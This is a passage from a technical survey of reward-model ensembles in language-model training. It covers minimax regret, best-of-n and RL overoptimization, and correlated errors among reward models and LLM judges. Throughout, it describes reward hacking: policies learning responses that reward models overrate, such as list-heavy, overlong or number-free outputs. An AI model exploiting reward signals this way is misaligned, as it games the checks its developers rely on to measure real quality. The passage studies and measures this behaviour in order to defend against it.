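minimize δ, subject to Mᵢ − sum over y of π(y) · rᵢ(y) ≤ δ for every model i

The problem has one constraint per model, plus the requirement that the probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1, so a computer can solve it quickly even for thousands of responses. For A, B and C, the solution returns A 30% of the time, B 41% and C 28%. Its regret is 2.37 under each of the three models, while always returning C has a largest regret of 4.

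The same program finds which weights on the models make the problem hardest: 28% for R1, 41% for R2 and 30% for R3. With these weights, A, B and C all have an average score of 4.54. A developer who uses minimax regret to avoid assigning probabilities to the models therefore acts as if they had assigned these weights.

Mixing doesn't remove the problem with E. When E is in the pool, the best mixture returns E 59% of the time and A the rest of the time. If R1 scored E 100 instead of 20, E's share would rise to 92%.

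A developer can also spread the regret across prompts without randomizing. Suppose three prompts have the same table of scores, and the policy returns A to the first, B to the second and C to the third. Its average regret is 2.33 under R1, 2.67 under R2 and 2 under R3. If the same reward model is right on every prompt, the worst-case average is therefore 2.67. If a different model could be right on each prompt, the worst-case average is the mean of each prompt's largest regret, which is 4.67.

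For a real language model, nobody can list every response to find Mᵢ. Mᵢ could be estimated by training a separate policy against each reward model and using that policy's average score, but the policy will probably exploit the reward model's faults, which makes the estimate too high. Restricting the policies that count as competitors would help. If none of them could make a response more than 20 times as likely as the starting policy does, E, which the starting policy writes once in 1,000 tries, could appear at most 2% of the time. The highest average score under R1 would then be 6.28, not 20. A KL limit is much looser. If the starting policy writes A, B and C about equally often, a limit of 1.1 nats allows a policy to always return A, but it also allows one that returns E about 24% of the time.

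### Decisions with several steps

Minimax regret is harder to compute when an agent makes a series of decisions and there are too many possible reward functions to list. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) studies this case. A Markov decision process models an agent that moves between states by taking actions and collects a reward for each action. The paper assumes that each reward lies between an upper and a lower bound.

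The linear program then needs a constraint for every combination of a possible reward function and a competing policy. It is enough to consider reward functions that put each reward at one of its bounds, but 50 uncertain rewards still give 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, of these. Regan and Boutilier therefore add constraints one at a time:

1. Find the best policy for the constraints listed so far.
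2. Search for the reward function and competing policy that give this policy the largest regret.
3. If that regret is higher than the program allowed for, add the new constraint and repeat. Otherwise, the policy is optimal.

The algorithm usually needs few rounds, but the second step is slow because it searches over whole policies. The exact method was practical only for small problems. A faster approximation had an average error well under 10% in tests on small random problems. Maximizing the worst-case reward was much quicker because it needs only two linear programs.

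The main aim was to reduce the number of questions a user must answer about the rewards. Each question is whether a particular reward is above the midpoint of its range, and the method chooses rewards that are both uncertain and important to the current policy or its strongest competitor. In problems with 10 states and 5 actions, it found a policy with zero regret after fewer than 100 questions on average. By then it had removed only about a third of the total uncertainty. An ensemble developer could use the same idea to decide which responses people should compare next, since many disagreements between models don't affect the choice.

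Later work extends the computation. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) looks for a faster way to list the policies that are optimal under at least one possible reward function. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) also allows the effects of actions to be uncertain. Its algorithm is exact when the uncertainties are independent, and otherwise trades accuracy for speed.

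### Using demonstrations to limit the reward functions

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from examples of expert behaviour. Many reward functions can fit the same examples, so Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy to have low regret across a set of them. Their method, PAGAR, repeatedly trains a second policy to score as highly as possible under the current reward function, trains the main policy to catch up, and changes the reward function to widen the gap between the two.

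The set includes only reward functions under which no policy beats the expert by more than a fixed amount. This condition would also exclude many exploits. Suppose a person has written A as a good answer to the prompt, and a developer ignores any reward model whose top-scoring answer beats A by more than 6 points. With E in the pool, R1's top-scoring answer beats A by 14 points, so the developer ignores R1. Under R2 and R3 alone, C has the lowest maximum regret, at 3, and E has the highest, at 9. A limit that is too strict would also exclude models that correctly score other answers much higher than the person's.

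Zhou and Li proved that the trained policy is acceptable for the task under certain conditions, including that some policy has low regret under every reward function in the set. They tested PAGAR on maze agents and simulated robots. In the mazes, it learned from ten demonstrations with less practice than the methods it was built on, and it performed better than they did when the maze differed from the one in the demonstrations. On four robot tasks that used only recorded data, it improved the average score on three and matched the existing method on the fourth. None of these tests involved a language model or a reward ensemble.

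### A test on a language model

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied minimax regret to a language model, but with a single reward model. They assume the reward model's scores for the responses to a prompt may be wrong by up to δ points in total, and look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

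The worst case has a simple form. All the error goes to one response, the one with the highest value of r(y) − δ · π(y), which is a response that scores well but that the policy seldom returns. The best policy therefore gives some probability to close competitors of the top response. Each competitor gets

π(y) = max(0, r(y) − t)/δ

where t is a threshold that falls as δ grows, and the top response gets the rest. Taking the ensemble's mean scores as r and setting δ to 2, the threshold is 4, and the policy returns A 50% of the time, C 33% and B 17%. Maximizing the worst-case reward with the same δ would return each a third of the time, ignoring which has the higher score.

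If the reward model ranks every response correctly, the regret policy provably has at least as high a true reward as the worst-case policy. This assumption excludes the main danger, because overoptimization usually involves responses that the reward model ranks too highly. If E, with its mean of 6.67, were added to the pool, the regret policy with δ = 2 would return it 92% of the time.

In training, the method adds a bonus to high-scoring responses that the policy rarely generates, and increases δ as the policy moves away from its starting point. The experiment used a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with a larger reward model as the gold standard. The table shows each method's highest gold score as a gain over the starting policy, averaged over five runs.

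| Method | Peak gold score | Training score at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, smoothed, with growing δ | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO (an older reinforcement learning method) | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret, without smoothing | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Regret did far better than worst-case reward, and this comparison is the most informative because both methods had the same information about δ. Regret's lead over ordinary training is less certain. The version without smoothing, which follows the theory more closely, did worse than GRPO, so the gain depends on the practical adjustments. Wang and colleagues also used a stronger reward model to set the initial δ and tune the other settings, which a developer may not have.

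The table doesn't show that minimax regret combines an ensemble better than the mean or the variance penalty does. The regret method used one reward model, and both ensembles did worse than GRPO with a single reward model, which suggests that something other than the combining rule held them back. No published experiment appears to have trained a language model to minimize its largest regret across the members of a reward ensemble. A first test could need little extra compute, because best-of-n already produces every score the rule needs. A developer could apply minimax regret to the same samples as the mean and the minimum, and check whether it starts selecting exploits as n grows.

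## Experiments on ensembles as optimization increases

Most of the experimental evidence on reward ensembles comes from simpler rules than minimax regret, mainly the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty. None of the studies in this section tested Borda count, minimax regret or maximal lotteries, and none singled out prompts on which the majority ranking forms a cycle. They do provide evidence on how much a cautious rule helps as optimization through search or training increases, and on what happens when all the models make the same mistake.

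### Five reward models that differ only in their seeds

In 2023 Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether ensembles reduce overoptimization in language models. They followed Gao and colleagues' design, in which a large "gold" reward model is used in place of human judgment. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and each of the five reward models in the main experiments had 44 million. The reward models learned from comparisons on 46,000 prompts, with the gold model's labels all correct in one version and a random quarter of them flipped in the other.

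The best-of-n tests went up to 12,500 samples, or about 8.4 nats of KL divergence. With correct labels, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all avoided overoptimization, and their final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for a single reward model. With flipped labels, the gain reached about 75%, but the gold score under the mean rose and then fell as n grew. It did not fall under the minimum or the variance penalty (with λ = 0.5).

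The ensembles were less effective under reinforcement learning with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but didn't prevent it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 did prevent it, without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which kept its gold score well below the ensembles'. With flipped labels, the mean did best at a KL penalty of 0.1, while the minimum and the variance penalty did best at 0.01.

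Ensembles also helped when the researchers used reward models with 1.3 billion parameters, almost as many as the policy, and when they changed the amount of training data. A developer can therefore combine an ensemble with larger models or more data.

### Changing the pretraining seed

Coste and colleagues' five models all started from the same pretrained language model, so they may have shared many of its errors. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this in the same year. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that are consistent with the source. People provided the preference labels for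 the first two tasks.

On held-out examples like those in the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest models chose the better Reddit summary 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed much more on responses that search had selected. When one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.2 points above a typical summary. Other models with the same pretraining seed scored that choice 2.0 points above a typical summary, and models with a different seed scored it 1.7 points above. Two models with the same pretraining seed picked the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two models with different seeds.

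The reward models' rankings of the policy's outputs agreed even less as reinforcement learning continued, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining seeds.

The researchers then built ensembles of five models that differed either in pretraining seed or only in fine-tuning seed. The table shows how the smallest models performed on the assistant task after reinforcement learning, as scored by a larger reward model. A smaller KL penalty means stronger optimization.

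| KL penalty | Single model | Mean, same pretraining | Mean, different pretraining | Mean minus SD, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

The choice of ensemble hardly matters at the strongest penalty. At the weakest penalty, every score drops, but the ensemble with different pretraining seeds keeps most of its gain, while the single model falls far below its earlier score. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the ensembles' scores are still rising at the weakest penalty tested.

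Subtracting the standard deviation did not reliably help under strong optimization. At the weakest penalty on both the assistant and Reddit tasks, it raised the smallest models' score when they shared a pretraining seed and lowered it when they didn't. Each comparison uses only two scores, so the pattern may be chance.

### Exploits that every model rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for ways in which the trained policies differed sharply from both the starting policy and the human preference data. They found five that the ensembles did not prevent:

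- On the assistant task, about 8% of the responses in the preference data contained a list, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training, the figure was about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The passages that they copied from the original post also doubled in length.
- News summaries trained for consistency with the source became shorter.
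- They also left out numbers, which makes a contradiction less likely but the summary less useful.

The researchers' explanation is that ensembles measure uncertainty fairly well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but underestimate it far from the training data. Training can move a policy to responses where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Shared errors can also affect the evaluation, because the larger reward model that produced the scores was trained on the same data as the ensemble. When the researchers instead used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on this data, to compare the outputs, they found a larger decline under reinforcement learning, so the table above may understate it.

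### Why the two studies differ on the minimum

Coste and colleagues found the minimum effective, while Eisenstein and colleagues considered it inferior to the alternatives overall. The second judgment comes from best-of-n, because the published reinforcement learning tables don't include the minimum. Here are the win rates against the starting policy, in per cent, for ensembles with different pretraining seeds:

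| Task and model size | Mean | Median | Mean minus SD | Minimum | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 220M | 72.1 | 71.5 | 73.1 | 72.7 | 68.5 |
| Reddit, 770M | 85.0 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 84.1 | 79.2 |
| Reddit, 3B | 90.0 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 88.3 | 85.3 |
| Assistant, 220M | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 74.1 | 72.7 |
| Assistant, 770M | 79.2 | 78.4 | 77.9 | 77.6 | 75.9 |
| Assistant, 3B | 81.6 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 79.2 | 77.9 |

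Taking the minimum score ranked last among the four rules in five of the six rows. But the differences between rules were small, and even the minimum beat a single model every time. Offsets between the models' scores can't explain the minimum's low ranking, since the researchers had trained the models to share a common zero.

Optimization pressure is a more likely explanation. These tests used 64 samples on the Reddit task and 32 on the assistant task, or about 3.2 and 2.5 nats, far below Coste and colleagues' 8.4. Caution has a drawback at every sample size, but it helps only when the sample contains a response that some model scores far too high.

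The running example shows how the better rule can change with n. Suppose the true quality of A, B and C is their mean score, the true quality of E is 0, and the starting policy writes E once in 1,000 tries and the others about equally often. The minimum picks B, which is worth 4.33. The mean picks A, which is worth 5, unless the sample includes E, in which case it picks E. At n = 64, the sample includes E 6% of the time, so the mean's choice is worth 4.69 on average, more than the minimum's 4.33. The two rules are equal at about n = 143, and at n = 12,500 the mean almost always picks E.

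Label noise also matters. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the mean did not overoptimize even at n = 12,500 when the labels were correct, so strong search alone did not make it fail. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly suggest that high variance may explain why cautious aggregation helped the smallest models on the Reddit task, which were the least accurate at 65.8%. Variance can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest models on the assistant task were only slightly more accurate (66.7%) and the minimum still performed worst there.

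The two studies are therefore compatible. Taking the minimum score helps most when the reward models are noisy and the search is long. Under milder conditions, it slightly lowers quality in exchange for protection that a developer doesn't need.

### Shared and model-specific error

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, from August 2026, gives a mathematical account of what an ensemble can and can't correct. In its simplest version, model j's score for a response y is the sum of four parts:

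rⱼ(y) = q(y) + bⱼ + c(y) + uⱼ(y)

Here q is the true quality, bⱼ is the model's offset on the prompt, c is the shared error that all the models make about y, and uⱼ is model j's own error. Suppose that the shared and model-specific errors are independent, that each averages zero over the response pool, and that the offsets are equal. With J models,

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

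average disagreement between models = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the variance across models that the variance penalty uses. Adding models reduces the second term of the first formula but leaves Var(c) unchanged. Var(c) doesn't appear in the second formula at all, so disagreement provides no information about shared error. A large disagreement can even accompany an accurate mean, if the models' own errors are large but mostly cancel.

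A more general argument needs no assumption about independence. Take any set of scores and suppose that a response's true quality is 8 points lower than we thought while the shared error is 8 points higher. Every score stays the same. No calculation that uses only the scores can therefore distinguish an excellent response from one that all the models overrate. (To keep the average error at zero, other responses need small changes in the opposite direction, which also leave their scores unchanged.)

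Suppose all three reward models in the running example score a new response, H, at 10. H's true value could be 10 or 2. In a pool with A, B and C, H is the Condorcet winner and has the highest Borda score, mean and minimum. The models agree on it completely, its regret is zero, and the maximal lottery always picks it. If H is an exploit, all of these rules fail, and only outside evidence, such as a human label or a program that checks the answer, can reveal the mistake.

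### The effective number of models

A simple formula converts correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent models. Suppose each of J models has an error with variance σ², and the errors of two models have an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the mean's error is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by J²:

[J · σ² + J(J − 1) · ρσ²] / J² = σ² · [1 + (J − 1)ρ] / J

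The mean of N independent models would have an error variance of σ²/N. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models:

N = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Five models with correlation ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent models. Averaging them reduces the typical error by 23%, whereas averaging five independent models would reduce it by 55%. Adding 45 more models with the same correlation raises the effective number only to 1.96, and it cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2, however many are added. Lowering ρ to 0.2 would help more, raising the effective number for five models to 2.8.

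This number describes typical errors, not rare extreme ones like the error on E.

### How the loss grows with more samples

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* also bounds how much true quality best-of-n can lose. The loss here is the gap in true quality between the best of K sampled responses and the one with the highest mean score. (This differs from the regret in minimax regret, which uses each model's own scores.)

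Since the chosen response has the highest mean score, any quality it lacks compared with the best response must be made up by a larger error. The loss is therefore at most the difference between the largest and smallest errors in the sample. If the tails of the errors are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, the largest of K errors averages at most √(2v log K), and the smallest is at most that far below zero. This gives

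average loss ≤ 2√(2v log K)

The models' offsets cancel. For the five models with ρ = 0.5 and σ = 1, v is 0.6, and the bound is 4.1 points with K = 32 samples and 5.8 points with K = 1,024. If the errors were independent, the bounds would be 2.4 and 3.3 points. Squaring the number of samples raises the bound by about 41%.

The bound is loose. The researchers simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and K with normally distributed errors, and the actual loss never exceeded 12% of the bound. Quality can rise even as the loss grows, because the best response in the sample also improves with K. As Gao and colleagues pointed out, independent normal errors slow the improvement without reversing it.

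Errors with heavier tails are more dangerous. E appears once in 1,000 responses and the mean overrates it by 6.7 points, so it adds only about 0.04 to the variance of the mean's error. But the bound holds for an error like this only if v is about 3.2, more than seventy times as large. A developer who estimated v from the ordinary variance of the errors would badly underestimate the risk.

The bound also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors still satisfy the bound's assumptions after each step. Reinforcement learning can break those assumptions because it repeatedly moves the policy towards responses that the reward models have overrated.

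### What training on a very large ensemble converges to

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion for training with a KL penalty. They consider a policy that is optimal for the mean score of J reward models, each produced independently by the same training procedure. As J grows, the difference in true quality between this policy and one trained on the procedure's average reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√J.

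If the average reward equals the true reward, a large enough ensemble is as good as the true reward. But if the procedure tends to produce models that overrate lists, a larger ensemble only brings the policy closer to one that writes too many lists. Averaging more models doesn't weaken the effect of this shared error, and the effect grows as β falls.

The same paper shows how to predict the effect of a combined score R without training a policy on it. The optimal policy's average true quality is

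average of [q(y) · exp(R(y)/β)] / average of exp(R(y)/β)

where both averages are over the starting policy's responses. R can come from any combining rule, so a developer with a gold model could use this formula to compare rules that nobody has yet tested in training.

With the true qualities assumed above, the starting policy's average quality in the running example is 4.66. Training on the mean raises it to 4.71 at β = 1, but lowers it to 4.59 at β = 0.5 and 0.44 at β = 0.2, as the policy produces E more often. Training on the Borda win rate keeps it at about 4.66 for all three values of β. A, B and C tie, so the policy learns nothing about which is best, but E ranks below them and stays rare.

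In the researchers' tests, about 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough to estimate the gain, but the estimate converged more slowly when β was small. In the example, this happens because at β = 0.2 the true answer depends almost entirely on E, and a sample of 1,000 responses misses E 37% of the time.

### Measuring errors against an imperfect judge

To estimate the correlation between models' errors, a developer needs to know the true quality of the responses. In Coste and colleagues' design, the gold model defines true quality, so it is known. With human preferences, researchers often use a stronger judge instead, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* shows how this can mislead.

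Every error a developer computes this way also contains the judge's own error, with its sign reversed. Suppose five models and the judge all have independent errors with a variance of 1. The errors of any two models will then appear to have a correlation of 0.5, and the effective number of models will appear to be 1.7 when it is really 5.

The remedy is to use two judges whose errors are unrelated. The developer measures the models' errors once against each judge and calculates the covariance between the two sets of errors, so that the judges' own errors cancel on average. Suitable judges are hard to find. When the researchers compared two held-out judges from different model families, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on GSM8K's maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two accurate judges' scores would not be negatively correlated, so at least one judge measured open-ended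 quality poorly.

### A comparison of six rules

The researchers ran two tests with five reward models from three families. In the first, an ensemble of four models had an effective size of only about 1.5. For two small policies and 32 candidates per prompt, moving from one model to four reduced the overstatement of the chosen response's quality by 33% and 46%, but reduced the loss in quality by only 10% and 16%. An ensemble can therefore make scores much more accurate without leading to much better choices of response. However, the single model was the same one throughout, so it may account for some of the difference.

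The second test avoided this problem by trying all 31 combinations of the five models on GSM8K, where a program can check the answers. The policy, SmolLM2, had 360 million parameters and wrote 32 candidates for each problem. On the 120 test problems, the full ensemble chose this many correct answers under each rule:

| Rule | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Minimum | 13 |
| Variance penalty | 13 |
| Weights that minimize the variance of the combined error | 13 |
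| Mean | 12 |
| CARE, which tries to model influences that several judges share | 11 |
| Best single model, chosen in advance | 9 |

No rule was reliably better than the mean. The top three rules each found one more correct answer than the mean, and the 95% confidence interval for their advantage ran from about −2 to +4 percentage points. Using all five models beat using one by 2.8 points on average.

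This is weak evidence that the rules are equally good. The policy was right only about 3% of the time, and 44 of the 120 problems had a correct answer among the candidates. The test can't rule out a 4-point advantage, which would be a large improvement on the mean's 10%. A search over 32 candidates was also too short to find many rare exploits, and the results come from one task and one small policy.

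### Effective votes in panels of language models

Researchers have measured the effective number of votes more carefully for panels of LLM judges. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* have an average error correlation of 0.39, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 effective votes. At the same correlation, five judges provide almost 2.0, and no number of judges could provide more than about 2.6.

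The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although less than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. On a second dataset of the same kind, the best single judge was right 84% of the time and the panel only 78%. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating each one's typical mistakes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when the method could use the correct answers. The panel also had about two effective votes on RewardBench, a set of paired responses closer to what reward models score.

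Adding many more judges made little difference. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) measured between 2.0 and 2.2 effective votes for a panel of 32 on three tasks, but they mainly argue that the number depends on what the panel is for. The usual formula marks each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the majority human label. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third, the formula treats a judge that picks the second as just as wrong as one that picks the third.

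Li and colleagues therefore also compared the share of judges choosing each label with the share among 100 people. By this measure, the 32 judges were as accurate as a random sample of 2.3 to 3.8 people. The lower figure is appropriate for a panel whose members estimate one truth, and the higher for a panel that should reflect the spread of human opinion. A third measure, the variety of the judges' errors, gave 4.2 to 6.5, but greater variety did not always bring the panel closer to the human shares.

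Choosing members for their differences can help more than adding members. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. The best replacements raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and its measured variety by 25% to 56%. These swaps removed judges ranked between 1st and 6th in individual accuracy and added judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. Since Li and colleagues chose and tested the panels on the same items, luck may account for part of the gain in accuracy.

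Both studies used fixed sets of items. The judges' errors could be more strongly correlated on the responses that a long search selects, because a response that all the judges overrate is more likely to win. A developer who wants the effective number for an ensemble under optimization should measure it on responses that the optimized policy writes.

### Medians when some scores are badly wrong

If errors are mostly independent but sometimes extreme, a median may do better than a mean. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) tested this with panels of three LLM judges drawn from 13 open models. The judges rated responses on up to five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity. The researchers then replaced up to half of the judges' ratings with faulty ones and measured how far each panel's combined rating was from a reference rating.

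They compared the mean with two kinds of median. The first takes the middle score for each quality separately. The second, the geometric median, treats each judge's ratings as a point in space and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. With one quality and an odd number of judges, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

The results depended on the type of fault:

- When 30% of the ratings had each quality set at random to the top or bottom of the scale, the geometric median's typical error on HelpSteer 2 was 1.18 points for one panel, compared with about 1.45 for the mean.
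- When faulty ratings were all zeros or the reverse of the correct ones, the mean and the geometric median were within 0.3 points of each other.
- With no added faults, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% larger than the mean's, and usually about 1% larger.
- When the added errors were random but unbiased, the mean was slightly better.

The most dramatic result came with extreme outliers in 40% of the ratings, where the mean's typical error was about 4,951 points and the geometric median's was about 9.2. The median failed too because, if the faults are independent, at least two of the three judges are faulty 35% of the time. The result is less important than it looks because a developer could prevent both errors by clipping the ratings to HelpSteer 2's scale of 0 to 4.

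Acharya and colleagues added faults at random, whereas a search selects for responses that exploit them. The median of three reward models overrates a response only when at least two of the models do. If each model independently overrates 1% of responses, the median overrates about 3 in 10,000. A sample of 64 would rarely include one of these, but a sample of 12,500 would include about four. In Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-n tests, which did involve search, the median had a slightly lower win rate than the mean on both tasks and at every model size.
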